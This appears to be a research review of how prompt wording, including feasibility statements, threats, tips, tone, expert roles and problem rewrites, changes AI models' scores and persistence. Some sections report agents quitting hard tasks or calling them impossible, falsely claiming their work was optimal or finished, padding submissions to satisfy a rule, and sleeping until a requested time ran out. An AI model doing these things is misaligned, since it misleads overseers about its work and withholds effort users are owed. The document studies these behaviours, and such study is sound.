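Even a full list of failures would not show what a prompt contributed. Published successes show how common a style of prompt is among solutions, but a tester needs to know what fraction of all the runs using that style produced a solution. Suppose a company tries an elaborate prompt on 90 hard problems and a plain one on 10, and each succeeds a tenth of the time. The elaborate prompt produces nine solutions and the plain one produces one. Someone who sees only those ten solutions could conclude that elaborate prompts work better, although the wording made no difference.

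The bias can also run the other way, because researchers may try a plain prompt first and write a longer one only for the problems that the plain prompt doesn't solve. The longer prompt is then tested on harder problems, so its success rate understates how well it works. Only a comparison on the same problems avoids both biases, and OpenAI's document on the cycle double cover proof includes none. Given the attention that the proof received, it would have taken little effort to add a few runs without the feasibility statement, or with only the statement of the conjecture.

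Epoch AI may fill part of this gap. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), it normally gives a model four runs on each open problem, with up to one million output tokens per run. It also hopes to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics and share the results. Because every model gets the same problems, the failures would count along with the successes. On problems this hard, both the plain prompts and those borrowed from the discoveries may fail nearly every time, leaving little to compare except how long each model worked.

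## Why models decline hard tasks or stop early

Fulcrum Research, a group that studies how AI agents behave on long tasks, published results in June 2026 for agents that worked on the same tasks with and without a feasibility statement, a comparison that the mathematical cases lack. It ran each version several times and measured the agents' scores and how much of their budget they used.

### Learning a hidden judge's taste

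Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* introduced the task, in which an agent writes guidelines for composing poems, a second model follows them to write poems, and a third model, the judge, scores the poems against a rubric that the agent never sees. The rubrics give points for features of various poets' styles, including Milton's. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget. The agent chooses how many poems to submit at a time, studies the scores and revises its guidelines until it decides to stop. Fulcrum then tests the final guidelines on new topics. On Fulcrum's scale, 0 roughly matches poems written without guidance, and 1 matches poems by a model that can read the rubric.

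Like a researcher on an open problem, an agent in this position gets feedback but doesn't know how good the best possible answer is, so it has to decide for itself when more work is pointless. Fulcrum split performance into efficiency (how much the score improves per label) and propensity (how many labels the agent uses before it stops). An agent with a low score may have learned little from each label, or it may have learned quickly and quit with most of its budget left.

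By default, agents left labels unused. When Fulcrum gave them larger budgets, they used more labels but a smaller share of what they had. More labels did not always help. Fulcrum reports that Claude Fable 5 beat every other model at the smaller budgets, but at the largest it stopped improving and performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The feasibility statement told the agent that the task was "learnable from train feedback", meaning from the scores it received. It added that some set of guidelines could score near perfect, for example around 9 on the judge's scale, and that an agent scoring around 4 was still far from the best. With 1,000 labels, the statement substantially improved the results of Opus 4.6, the agent in most of the experiments. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, adding only the statement raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

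In runs with 10,000 labels, Fulcrum combined the statement with general advice on how to search. Agents with this prompt finished with higher scores than agents without it, even though they stopped after fewer labels. They also wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens, so they apparently put more thought into each batch of results. A tester who measured persistence by the number of labels would have concluded that the prompt made agents give up sooner.

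Fulcrum attributes the gain to a change in what the agent believes about the task's feasibility. But the statement also told the agent that a score of 9 was possible. An agent that has scored 4 and doesn't know the maximum may reasonably think it is near the top. If it knows about the 9, it can infer that it has missed a large part of the rubric, without becoming any more confident in its own ability. The two effects are hard to separate because Fulcrum's comparison doesn't include a version that gives the assurance without the numbers. Fulcrum could also make the statement truthfully because it had created the rubrics.

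The setting is narrow, since all five judges graded poetry. Opus 4.6 was also both agent and judge in most runs, which may have helped it guess what the judge wanted. But GPT-5.5 didn't have this advantage and gained even more from the statement.

### Telling agents to keep working

Urging models to try harder worked much less well. Fulcrum tried a long instruction about what it means to really try at a task, without mentioning the specific task, and lists it as ineffective. In another experiment, the harness intercepted and saved every final submission, then sent the agent a message to "work harder" and look for new ideas. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed to have reached a plateau or run out of options. One wrote, "I've exhausted meaningful variations," and another called its submission "the optimal solution". They kept answering the messages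 but stopped requesting scores, with more than half of their labels unused on average.

The follow-up messages in the AdaBoost work and most of the reopened Claude Sonnet 5.5 sessions had similar results. An agent that has just said its work is finished has little reason to change its mind when the next message adds nothing new about the task.

Fulcrum also tried blocking the final submission until the agent had used 95% of its labels, and told the agent about the rule. Agents submitted large batches of poems under guidelines they had already tested, just to reach the threshold, and learned little from the extra scores.

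Two other changes to the harness worked better. In one, each time an agent submitted, a fresh agent took over with the saved guidelines, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier scores. In the other, the harness regularly condensed the agent's earlier text. The handoffs and the prompt together roughly doubled the score at every budget.

Asking a model to work for a specific time is more precise than telling it to "work harder", and some models follow the request. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) added such a request to 222 tasks and tested three agents at three durations per task. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. At the longest duration for each task, Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time.

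The extra time seldom improved the result. For all three agents, the longest and shortest requests produced the same score on nearly two thirds of tasks, and the longest did better on about a quarter. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour, but with one run per duration, that difference could be luck. The overall pattern is a reason to question how much OpenAI's eight-hour instruction contributed to the cycle double cover proof.

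### An "open problem" effect that disappeared

If a model does better when a prompt says a task is feasible, it might do worse when a prompt suggests that nobody has solved it. *When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved* (Sai, 2026) reports a pilot test of this with 20 solvable problems and a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Each problem appeared in four versions: neutral, already solved, contest-style, and possibly open. The model answered 60% of the problems correctly with the neutral wording and 45% with the "possibly open" wording.

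Sai then repeated those two versions but asked the model to give its final answer before the explanation, and it scored 55% on both. Much of the original gap had come from the format of the replies and how the scoring program extracted answers from them. In some cases the model may have found the right answer but stated it where the program missed it.

The original gap was also only three problems, 12 correct against 9. If the wording made no difference and exactly three problems changed between right and wrong, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. If more than three changed, some in each direction, a net difference of three would be even weaker evidence.

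Sai describes the result as too small and too specific to one model to support broad claims, and results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence about the systems now used on open problems. The pilot is more useful as a warning about method. A prompt that makes a model hedge also changes the form of its answer, and an automatic grader can wrongly score that change as a loss of ability.

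### Whether models underestimate themselves

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that models refuse hard tasks because they became able to solve long-standing problems before their training data showed that they could. On this view, their pessimism is out of date and should fade as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data and turn up in the models' web searches.

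However, researchers who ask models to predict their own success mostly find them overconfident. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from three families estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time.

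Models are less confident on harder tasks, but their confidence doesn't fall enough. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own success with their results on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, the models overestimated their success by 13 to 38 percentage points. On the harder set, they all lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gap widened by 2 to 3 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%.

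So models do not underestimate their abilities in general, but Goedecke could still be right about famous problems. A Python exercise looks routine, while AES and the old conjectures come with a large literature describing experts' failed attempts. A model that declares a problem open is judging the problem and may not be estimating its own ability at all. It could therefore be overconfident on everyday tasks and still give too much weight to a problem's reputation.

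A model can also become more cautious and start declining tasks even when its estimate of its own ability barely changes. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts. Each paid one dollar for solving a programming task and cost one dollar for failing. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to roughly half, although its predicted chance of success had fallen only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed after a similar experience. Most hard-task prompts attach no penalty to failure, so this caution may matter less for them.

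Overconfidence can itself lead to early stopping, because a model that wrongly thinks it has finished has no reason to go on. Examples are easy to find in recent benchmarks:

- In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long cases on behalf of patients, 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. Only 3% of these early finishes contained no work at all.
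- In *WorldLeague* (2026), a test of physical tasks, Gemini typically made its unsuccessful claims of completion after 19% of its budget, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol made theirs after about 94% to 96%.
- In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play games such as StarCraft II. Their sessions almost never ended on a failing result, and in seven of nine models the last evaluation usually just retested an unchanged program.

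The Fulcrum agents called their guidelines optimal, which fits this pattern better than it fits self-doubt. The pattern would also explain why the feasibility statement worked and the exhortations didn't. An agent that thinks it has finished can dismiss a request for more effort, but it can't easily keep believing that once it has scored 4 and been told that 9 is achievable.

A model that stops early may not have been able to finish the task. *BABA-Bench* reports that agents left cases unfinished mainly because they hadn't found a route to the solution, so more steps might not have helped. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gives clearer examples of models giving up on problems they could solve. Its models had to divide a shared budget among several problems. Even when the budget was fairly generous, they sometimes started a problem they had already solved when it was given alone, then abandoned it before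 submitting an answer. The budget would have covered these problems, so the models failed because they used too little of it on them.

### Human habits of effort

Models learn from text written by people, who get bored and tired. Goedecke recalls that early coding agents asked to review every file in a codebase would check a few, treat the request as unreasonable and give up. Older models asked to count from zero to one hundred would count to ten and then skip to the end, "like a lazy human might". A person has good reasons to cut such a task short, but producing the full list takes a model little compute.

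If models judge a task by the effort it would take a person, they should overestimate their own working time, and some do. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too high and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too high, often because they predicted minutes for work that took seconds. The other two, both smaller open models, tended to guess too low.

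Newer agents seem to distinguish their own speed from a person's. The typical forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected were about 3 times too high for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 1.3 to 1.4 times too high for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as Fable 5 itself. Fable 5.1 still stopped early on most of the longest requests, so a mistaken sense of human effort is a poor explanation for its behaviour. Neither study tested whether models are more likely to decline tasks they expect to take longer.

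### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A model may also stop early because it treats the answer as too long for its output limit. This possibility was central to a 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. The paper tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

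Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and for the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Around that point the models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had most of their allowance of up to 64,000 tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the models were choosing not to write out long answers. In someone else's replication, a model had written, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which groups must cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, yet the models had received zero for failing to solve them.

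The first version of the reply assumed that models listed the full history of moves again at every step, which would have exhausted the allowance at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models did no such thing, and Lawsen corrected the estimate to about 10 tokens per move:

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Approximate tokens for the move list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
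| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

By this count, a solution for eight disks fits easily into 64,000 tokens, so the real limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen suggested that the models stopped by choice or misjudged how much room they had. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), many people hold a similar view, that models expect to run out of room and give up in advance.

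In an updated version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers, and replied that the models made mistakes long before length became a concern. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that makes an illegal move at that point has not stopped to save space. Models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm, and they failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits were not the main constraint with up to eight disks and 30,000 tokens.

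In the other experiment, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they were nearly always right. The test was small, and it changed the task as well as the framing, because a model that knows the method can write the program without having to carry out every move correctly itself.

There is evidence that models fail both because they refuse to try and because they lack the ability. Goedecke quotes DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the Apple experiments, as saying of the ten-disk puzzle that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", which is false. But Goedecke also tried a small Qwen model that had been modified to refuse less. It attempted the eight-disk puzzle and failed about halfway through. Reducing refusals led to more attempts, but the model still lacked the ability to finish. These are old models, and Goedecke thinks developers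 have since mostly stopped models from refusing long manual tasks.

Where models don't give up, their failed attempts are often longer than their successful ones. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. The models' reasoning was about twice as long on wrong answers as on right ones, and wrong answers still had longer reasoning when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. People, by contrast, spent longer on a given puzzle when they solved it than when they failed. The models' long failures also contained more hedging. A short run is therefore not a reliable sign of failure, and making a model work longer may only prolong an attempt that has already gone wrong. On some failing runs in *BAGEN* (2026), models were too slow to give up and still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the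 budget.

### Long contexts

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, including its own earlier work. In September 2025 Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much of its context remained and consistently underestimated the amount. When the model estimated that little was left, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls this "context anxiety".

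Reminders at the start of the prompt were not enough, and Cognition had to repeat them at the end. It also had success with enabling a context of one million tokens but capping use at 200,000, after which the model behaved as though it had ample room. Devin could do the same amount of work in 200,000 tokens as before, so this is good evidence that a model can stop early because it misjudges its limits. However, this is one company's account, and Cognition doesn't report the size of the effect.

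Fulcrum's results with handoffs and condensed contexts support the same conclusion. With a budget of 1,000 labels, agents given the feasibility statement already used nearly all of it, so they could hardly use more. Fulcrum divided the budget among five successive agents and told each that it had 200 labels. Together they wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens as a single agent with the same prompt, and they scored higher. The score gain per token stayed about the same, which suggests that the restarts helped mainly by keeping the agents thinking for longer. The extra thinking is probably not the only cause, because a new agent also starts without its predecessor's declarations that nothing more can be done, and it may try a different approach.

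The effect depends on the model. In *Compiled Agency*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly had its context condensed and still stopped after about the same total amount of work, while GPT-5.6-sol kept going far longer in its Civilization sessions, through dozens of condensations. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), by July 2026 Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, was calling Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. His comment is a customer's endorsement on the developer's website, and it is more about general trust than the specific problem of 2025.

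### A "motivation" signal inside a model

The reason a model gives for stopping may have little to do with the actual cause, so some researchers study its internal activity instead. They search for a direction in that activity, called a vector, that goes with some behaviour, then strengthen it to see whether the behaviour changes. Goedecke cites a published experiment that found and strengthened a "motivation" vector in Qwen-3.5-27B. If researchers can increase a model's willingness to work without adding knowledge, then at least part of its reluctance is separate from what it knows how to do. Goedecke gives no figures for how many more hard tasks the altered model solved.

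The label "motivation" may also be too specific. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits, including persistence, in a related Qwen model and concluded that they reflected a single "agency axis". Strengthening what looks like motivation might therefore make a model more inclined to act in general, whether or not acting is wise.

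In a behavioral study, *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that models' own reports of motivation matched differences in their choices, effort and performance, and that outside influences could change those reports. A model's reported reluctance may therefore help predict how hard it will work. But it doesn't show whether the model is reluctant because of the problem's reputation, because it believes the work is done, or because it misjudges its own limits, and a prompt that corrects one of these causes may not affect the others.

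## How tone, roles and formatting move benchmark scores

Models nearly always answer ordinary exam questions, so wording can do little to change how often they attempt them. These questions are also quick to run and easy to grade, and researchers have used them to test a lot of popular advice about prompts. Some of the most careful tests are the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports, which put the same questions to a model many times.

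### Threats and tips

Google co-founder Sergey Brin and others have said that models do better when users threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested threats and offers of money on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with a PhD in the subject score about 65%, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions, which included a $1,000 tip, a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy and an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed.

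Average scores barely changed. Testing eight prompt additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each at the usual threshold. All but one of these 15 involved the two Gemini models. The only notable gain, close to 10 percentage points, came when the prompt told Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. No other model gained much from that prompt.

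The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they sometimes responded to the email and ignored the question. They attempted fewer questions, so the lower scores don't mean that they became worse at engineering.

Results on single questions varied much more. Some additions raised the success rate on a question by up to 36 points, and others lowered it by up to 35. Luck probably accounts for part of this variation. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 tries with the same prompt will differ by 20 points or more about a fifth of the time.

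### How large swings cancel out

An earlier Wharton report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), makes luck a less likely explanation because it used 100 tries per question. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the GPQA questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The choice moved GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, sometimes favouring the polite version and sometimes the order. The differences balanced out over the whole set.

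An invented example with five questions shows how this can happen:

| Question | Success rate, polite | Success rate, order | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 0 |

Both prompts average 64%, although the typical question's score changed by 32 points between them. Someone comparing two models on a large benchmark can therefore ignore the choice between these prompts, but it matters when the test is a single question, such as an open problem or a cipher. A tester who knew the better wording for each question would score 80%, but the two averages don't show which wording that is.

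The swings may have been larger because the politeness test ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick the most likely next token at each step. If two answers are almost equally likely, a small change in wording can switch the model from one to the other in most runs. So a 60-point swing doesn't necessarily mean that "please" had much influence on the model's reasoning.

### Rudeness and emotion

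Small studies of tone have produced contradictory advice. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. When they reran the same questions in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

The follow-up also covered 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tried seven tones on four models and ran everything ten times:

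| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% (neutral) | 90.7% (threatening) | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% (threatening) | 81.3% (neutral) | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2% (threatening) | 82.4% (neutral) | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% (flattering) | 73.0% (polite) | 12.5 |

One model scored highest with threats and two others scored lowest with them, so this table doesn't support a general rule about tone. The 1.3-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, but the test compared repeated runs on the same 570 questions. It shows that the difference is stable for those questions, and a different set might favour another tone.

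In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) also ran each question ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts lowered the scores of the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects. When the researchers combined the subjects, most of the differences were no longer significant.

Interest in emotional wording goes back to EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method of adding emotionally charged phrases to a prompt. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method substantially changed performance across six models and 45 tasks. Emotional wording affects newer models much less. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics,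 DeepSeek scored 95.0% without the sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with it. Making the emotion stronger changed scores little on medical questions, and sentences written by people worked no better than those from GPT-4o.

The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where a speaker's feelings might matter. Zhao and colleagues also point out that an average change near zero often combines small gains and small losses. They trained a program to pick an emotion for each question, and this worked modestly better than using one emotion throughout.

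Tone can affect answers in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that positive emotional prompts made a model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The paper tested only one model family, but testers who encourage a model warmly may want to check whether this makes it more likely to report good news.

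### Expert roles

Another common piece of advice is to tell the model that it is an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested this on six models. Every version of the expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, and the shortest version lowered it least. On MT-Bench, which scores the quality of open-ended answers, long descriptions of an expert helped in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from text.

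The split may arise because graders of open-ended answers give higher scores to answers that sound expert. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles made answers more structured and more professional in tone, but harder to read and less direct. Its graders were AI models, which may score long answers and technical vocabulary more highly. An expert role could then raise the score without making the answer more correct.

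*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), however, found that role phrases improved accuracy on reasoning problems across tasks and model sizes, and that replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered it. "Mathematician" worked best on algebra problems. Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since a role that prompts careful working could help with algebra but not with recalling a fact.

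Telling a model it is incompetent does little to limit it. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026), reasoning models given low-ability roles still reasoned well beyond what someone in that role should know. A role seems to change how a model presents itself more readily than what it can work out.

### Formatting

Early studies found that changes in a prompt's formatting or wording could greatly affect benchmark scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, including FormatSpread, a method for measuring how much a score varies with spacing, capital letters and separators. Another early study tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model did best. The largest gap in the review is from a 2024 study of Llama-2-70B-chat, whose accuracy was 45 points lower with the worst prompt than with the best. By then, people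 were also asking whether to greet a model or tip it, as USC Viterbi's *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024) recounts.

Formatting had a more consistent effect than politeness in the Wharton tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored lower when Meincke and colleagues removed an instruction on how to format the answer. Part of such a drop can come from how the grader finds the answer, as in Sai's pilot.

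According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, later models no longer need carefully chosen examples in the prompt. They can still be sensitive to phrasing, output format, the available tools and the way a task is spread over several turns. The last two are part of every long task but hardly arise with multiple-choice questions.

### Restating the problem

A tester can also change how the problem is stated. For *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and coding without changing their meaning or correct answers. Some rewrites spelled out intermediate goals, some recast the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or checking, and others removed the story and left only the underlying structure. Eight models each tried every version once, with the same instruction to reason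 step by step.

On average, the models solved 56.0% of the original problems. If a problem counts as solved when a model answers either the original or any rewrite correctly, the figure is 83.6%, a gain of 27.6 points. This is an upper limit, because a tester can pick the successful version only after seeing the results.

Extra tries explain some of the gain. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original problems in one try and 54.8% at least once in six tries. It reached 60.3% with the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original and the structured rewrites. So the rewrites added a good deal more than repetition did. They may also have produced some correct answers by chance, by making the answers more varied. One example from Zhang and colleagues is a logic question whose answer is either "valid" or "invalid", so any rewrite that made the model switch from its wrong answer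 would have counted as a success.

In a more realistic test on another 1,064 problems, GPT-4o had to choose in advance whether and how to rewrite each one. Without guidance, it rewrote 208 problems, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 points. With a guide to which rewrites had suited which types of problem in the first set, it rewrote 199, and accuracy rose by 11.0 points on those and by about 2 points over the whole set. A tester who had to choose beforehand therefore could not get most of the 27.6 points, at least with this simple guide.

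Careless rewriting can lower scores more than any change of tone. Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased grade-school math problems, and accuracy fell for all four models they tried, by up to about 8 points. Some paraphrases may have accidentally changed a problem.

Gains from a long search for better prompts can be just as fragile. *Less Is More* (Cázares, April 2026) reports tests of more than 40 prompts for a competition in equational reasoning, where the model has to decide whether one algebraic equation implies another in every system with a single operation. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got 59.75% of 400 hard problems right without added advice and 79.25% with the best prompt. On the competition's official benchmark, the same prompt scored 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% without advice. An earlier, simpler prompt scored lower than the best prompt on the 400 problems (71.8%)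 but higher on the official benchmark (65.3%).

Cázares had compared prompts on the 400 problems, so the winning prompt may have suited that particular mix. The official test also ran on a different provider's servers, with a higher output limit. Cázares says it had only 20 problems, so luck could account for a good part of the drop.

Most of these prompts supplied mathematical content, such as tables of counterexamples, which makes them closer to hints than to changes in wording. They also shifted the model's preference for one answer. Without advice, gpt-oss-120b was right on 83% of the true implications but only 38% of the false ones, because it answered "true" too readily. One prompt that pushed it toward "false" scored 78% on a set in which 65% of the answers were false, then 60% on a balanced set. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered "false" to every problem. Longer prompts were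 not reliably better. The longest scored 54% on a sample of 50 problems, while one of 289 bytes scored 62%.

### Whether wording matters less for stronger models

Changing the prompt barely affected GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions with three prompts: a minimal one, one that assigned an expert role and a detailed method, and one that demanded only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Switching off the models' thinking phase had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5 to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 to 95.4%.

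Scores this close to 100% leave almost no room for a better prompt to help, but a worse prompt could still have lowered them, and none did. The two smallest models scored only 57% to 63%, and their averages were also stable on this test, changing by no more than 1.5 points.

When Ku shuffled the order of the answer choices, the two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, but their overall scores barely changed because gains and losses were almost equal. The six stronger models switched on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions. Much of the small models' switching was probably ordinary variation between runs, since they often gave different answers to an unchanged question. Even so, a single answer from one of the stronger models was much more dependable.

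Telling a model to "think step by step" has also lost much of its value. Wharton's *Research & Insights* summarises a test in which the instruction gave modest average gains to models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer.

On the other side, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that commercial models still lose points when the prompt changes but the task doesn't. They added typos, extra text and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop from each kind of change. These are some of their average results, in percentage points:

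| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Added roles, emotion or explanation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-4b | 9.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The small Qwen model lost less than GPT-5 from added text and from paraphrases, so strength alone doesn't determine how sensitive a model is. The table exaggerates the typical effect because it shows the worst version in each group and each version was run only once. GPT-5 also used minimal reasoning in these runs, while Ku let it think. But more reasoning didn't eliminate the loss when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step. The average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

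Results on rewritten problems can suggest either that weaker models gain more from rewriting or that weaker and stronger models gain about equally. Choosing the best version afterwards raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 37.5 points and that of the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 21.3. But Llama had failed more of the original problems, and the rewrites turned 65% of its failures into correct answers, compared with 59% of DeepSeek's.

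The claim holds up reasonably well for average scores when a strong model has time to reason and only the tone or role changes. It is weaker for garbled text and for problems the model sometimes fails. Stronger models have fewer such problems on any given benchmark, so they look more robust, but these problems reappear on harder tasks. The best closed models in these comparisons, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so the evidence doesn't yet cover the strongest models of late 2026.

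### From short questions to long tasks

In nearly all of these experiments, models attempt almost every task. The results therefore show how wording affects the success rate among attempts, but provide little evidence about how it affects whether a model declines a task or gives up after ten minutes. A prompt that has no effect on GPQA scores could still affect whether a model spends an hour or a week on a cipher.

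Small effects can also build up over a long task. If a task has 50 points at which an agent has a 5% chance of giving up, the agent will get through all of them about 8% of the time. If a different wording lowers the chance of giving up to 2%, it will get through about 36% of the time. On a task with only one such point, the same change would raise its chance of getting through from 95% to 98%, a difference that a benchmark could easily miss.

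Wording might also matter less in a long task. An agent that can run tests has a chance to recover from a poor start, and the results it collects soon take up far more of its context than the opening prompt. The AgentTime experiments also showed that a prompt that makes an agent work longer may not help.

Fulcrum's feasibility statement also gives information about the problem, which a threat or a "please" does not. The weak effect of tips on exam questions is therefore poor evidence against such statements. It fits better with the weak results of Fulcrum's exhortations.

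A problem's name can also give a model misleading information. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) had GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Ong swapped the payoffs of the two moves, so that a sensible player would swap moves too. When the prompt named the game, both models still opened with "cooperate" in all 20 runs of every version. When Ong called the moves X and Y and replaced prison sentences with lost dollars, the models switched to the other move in 70% to 100% of runs.

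These models are older and the task is very short, but the mistake resembles that of a model that recognises a famous open problem and reports that it is open. In both cases the model responds to what it has learned about the name and neglects the task. Exam questions seldom have such a reputation, so benchmarks built from them would not reveal this mistake.

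## False successes when a prompt says a solution exists

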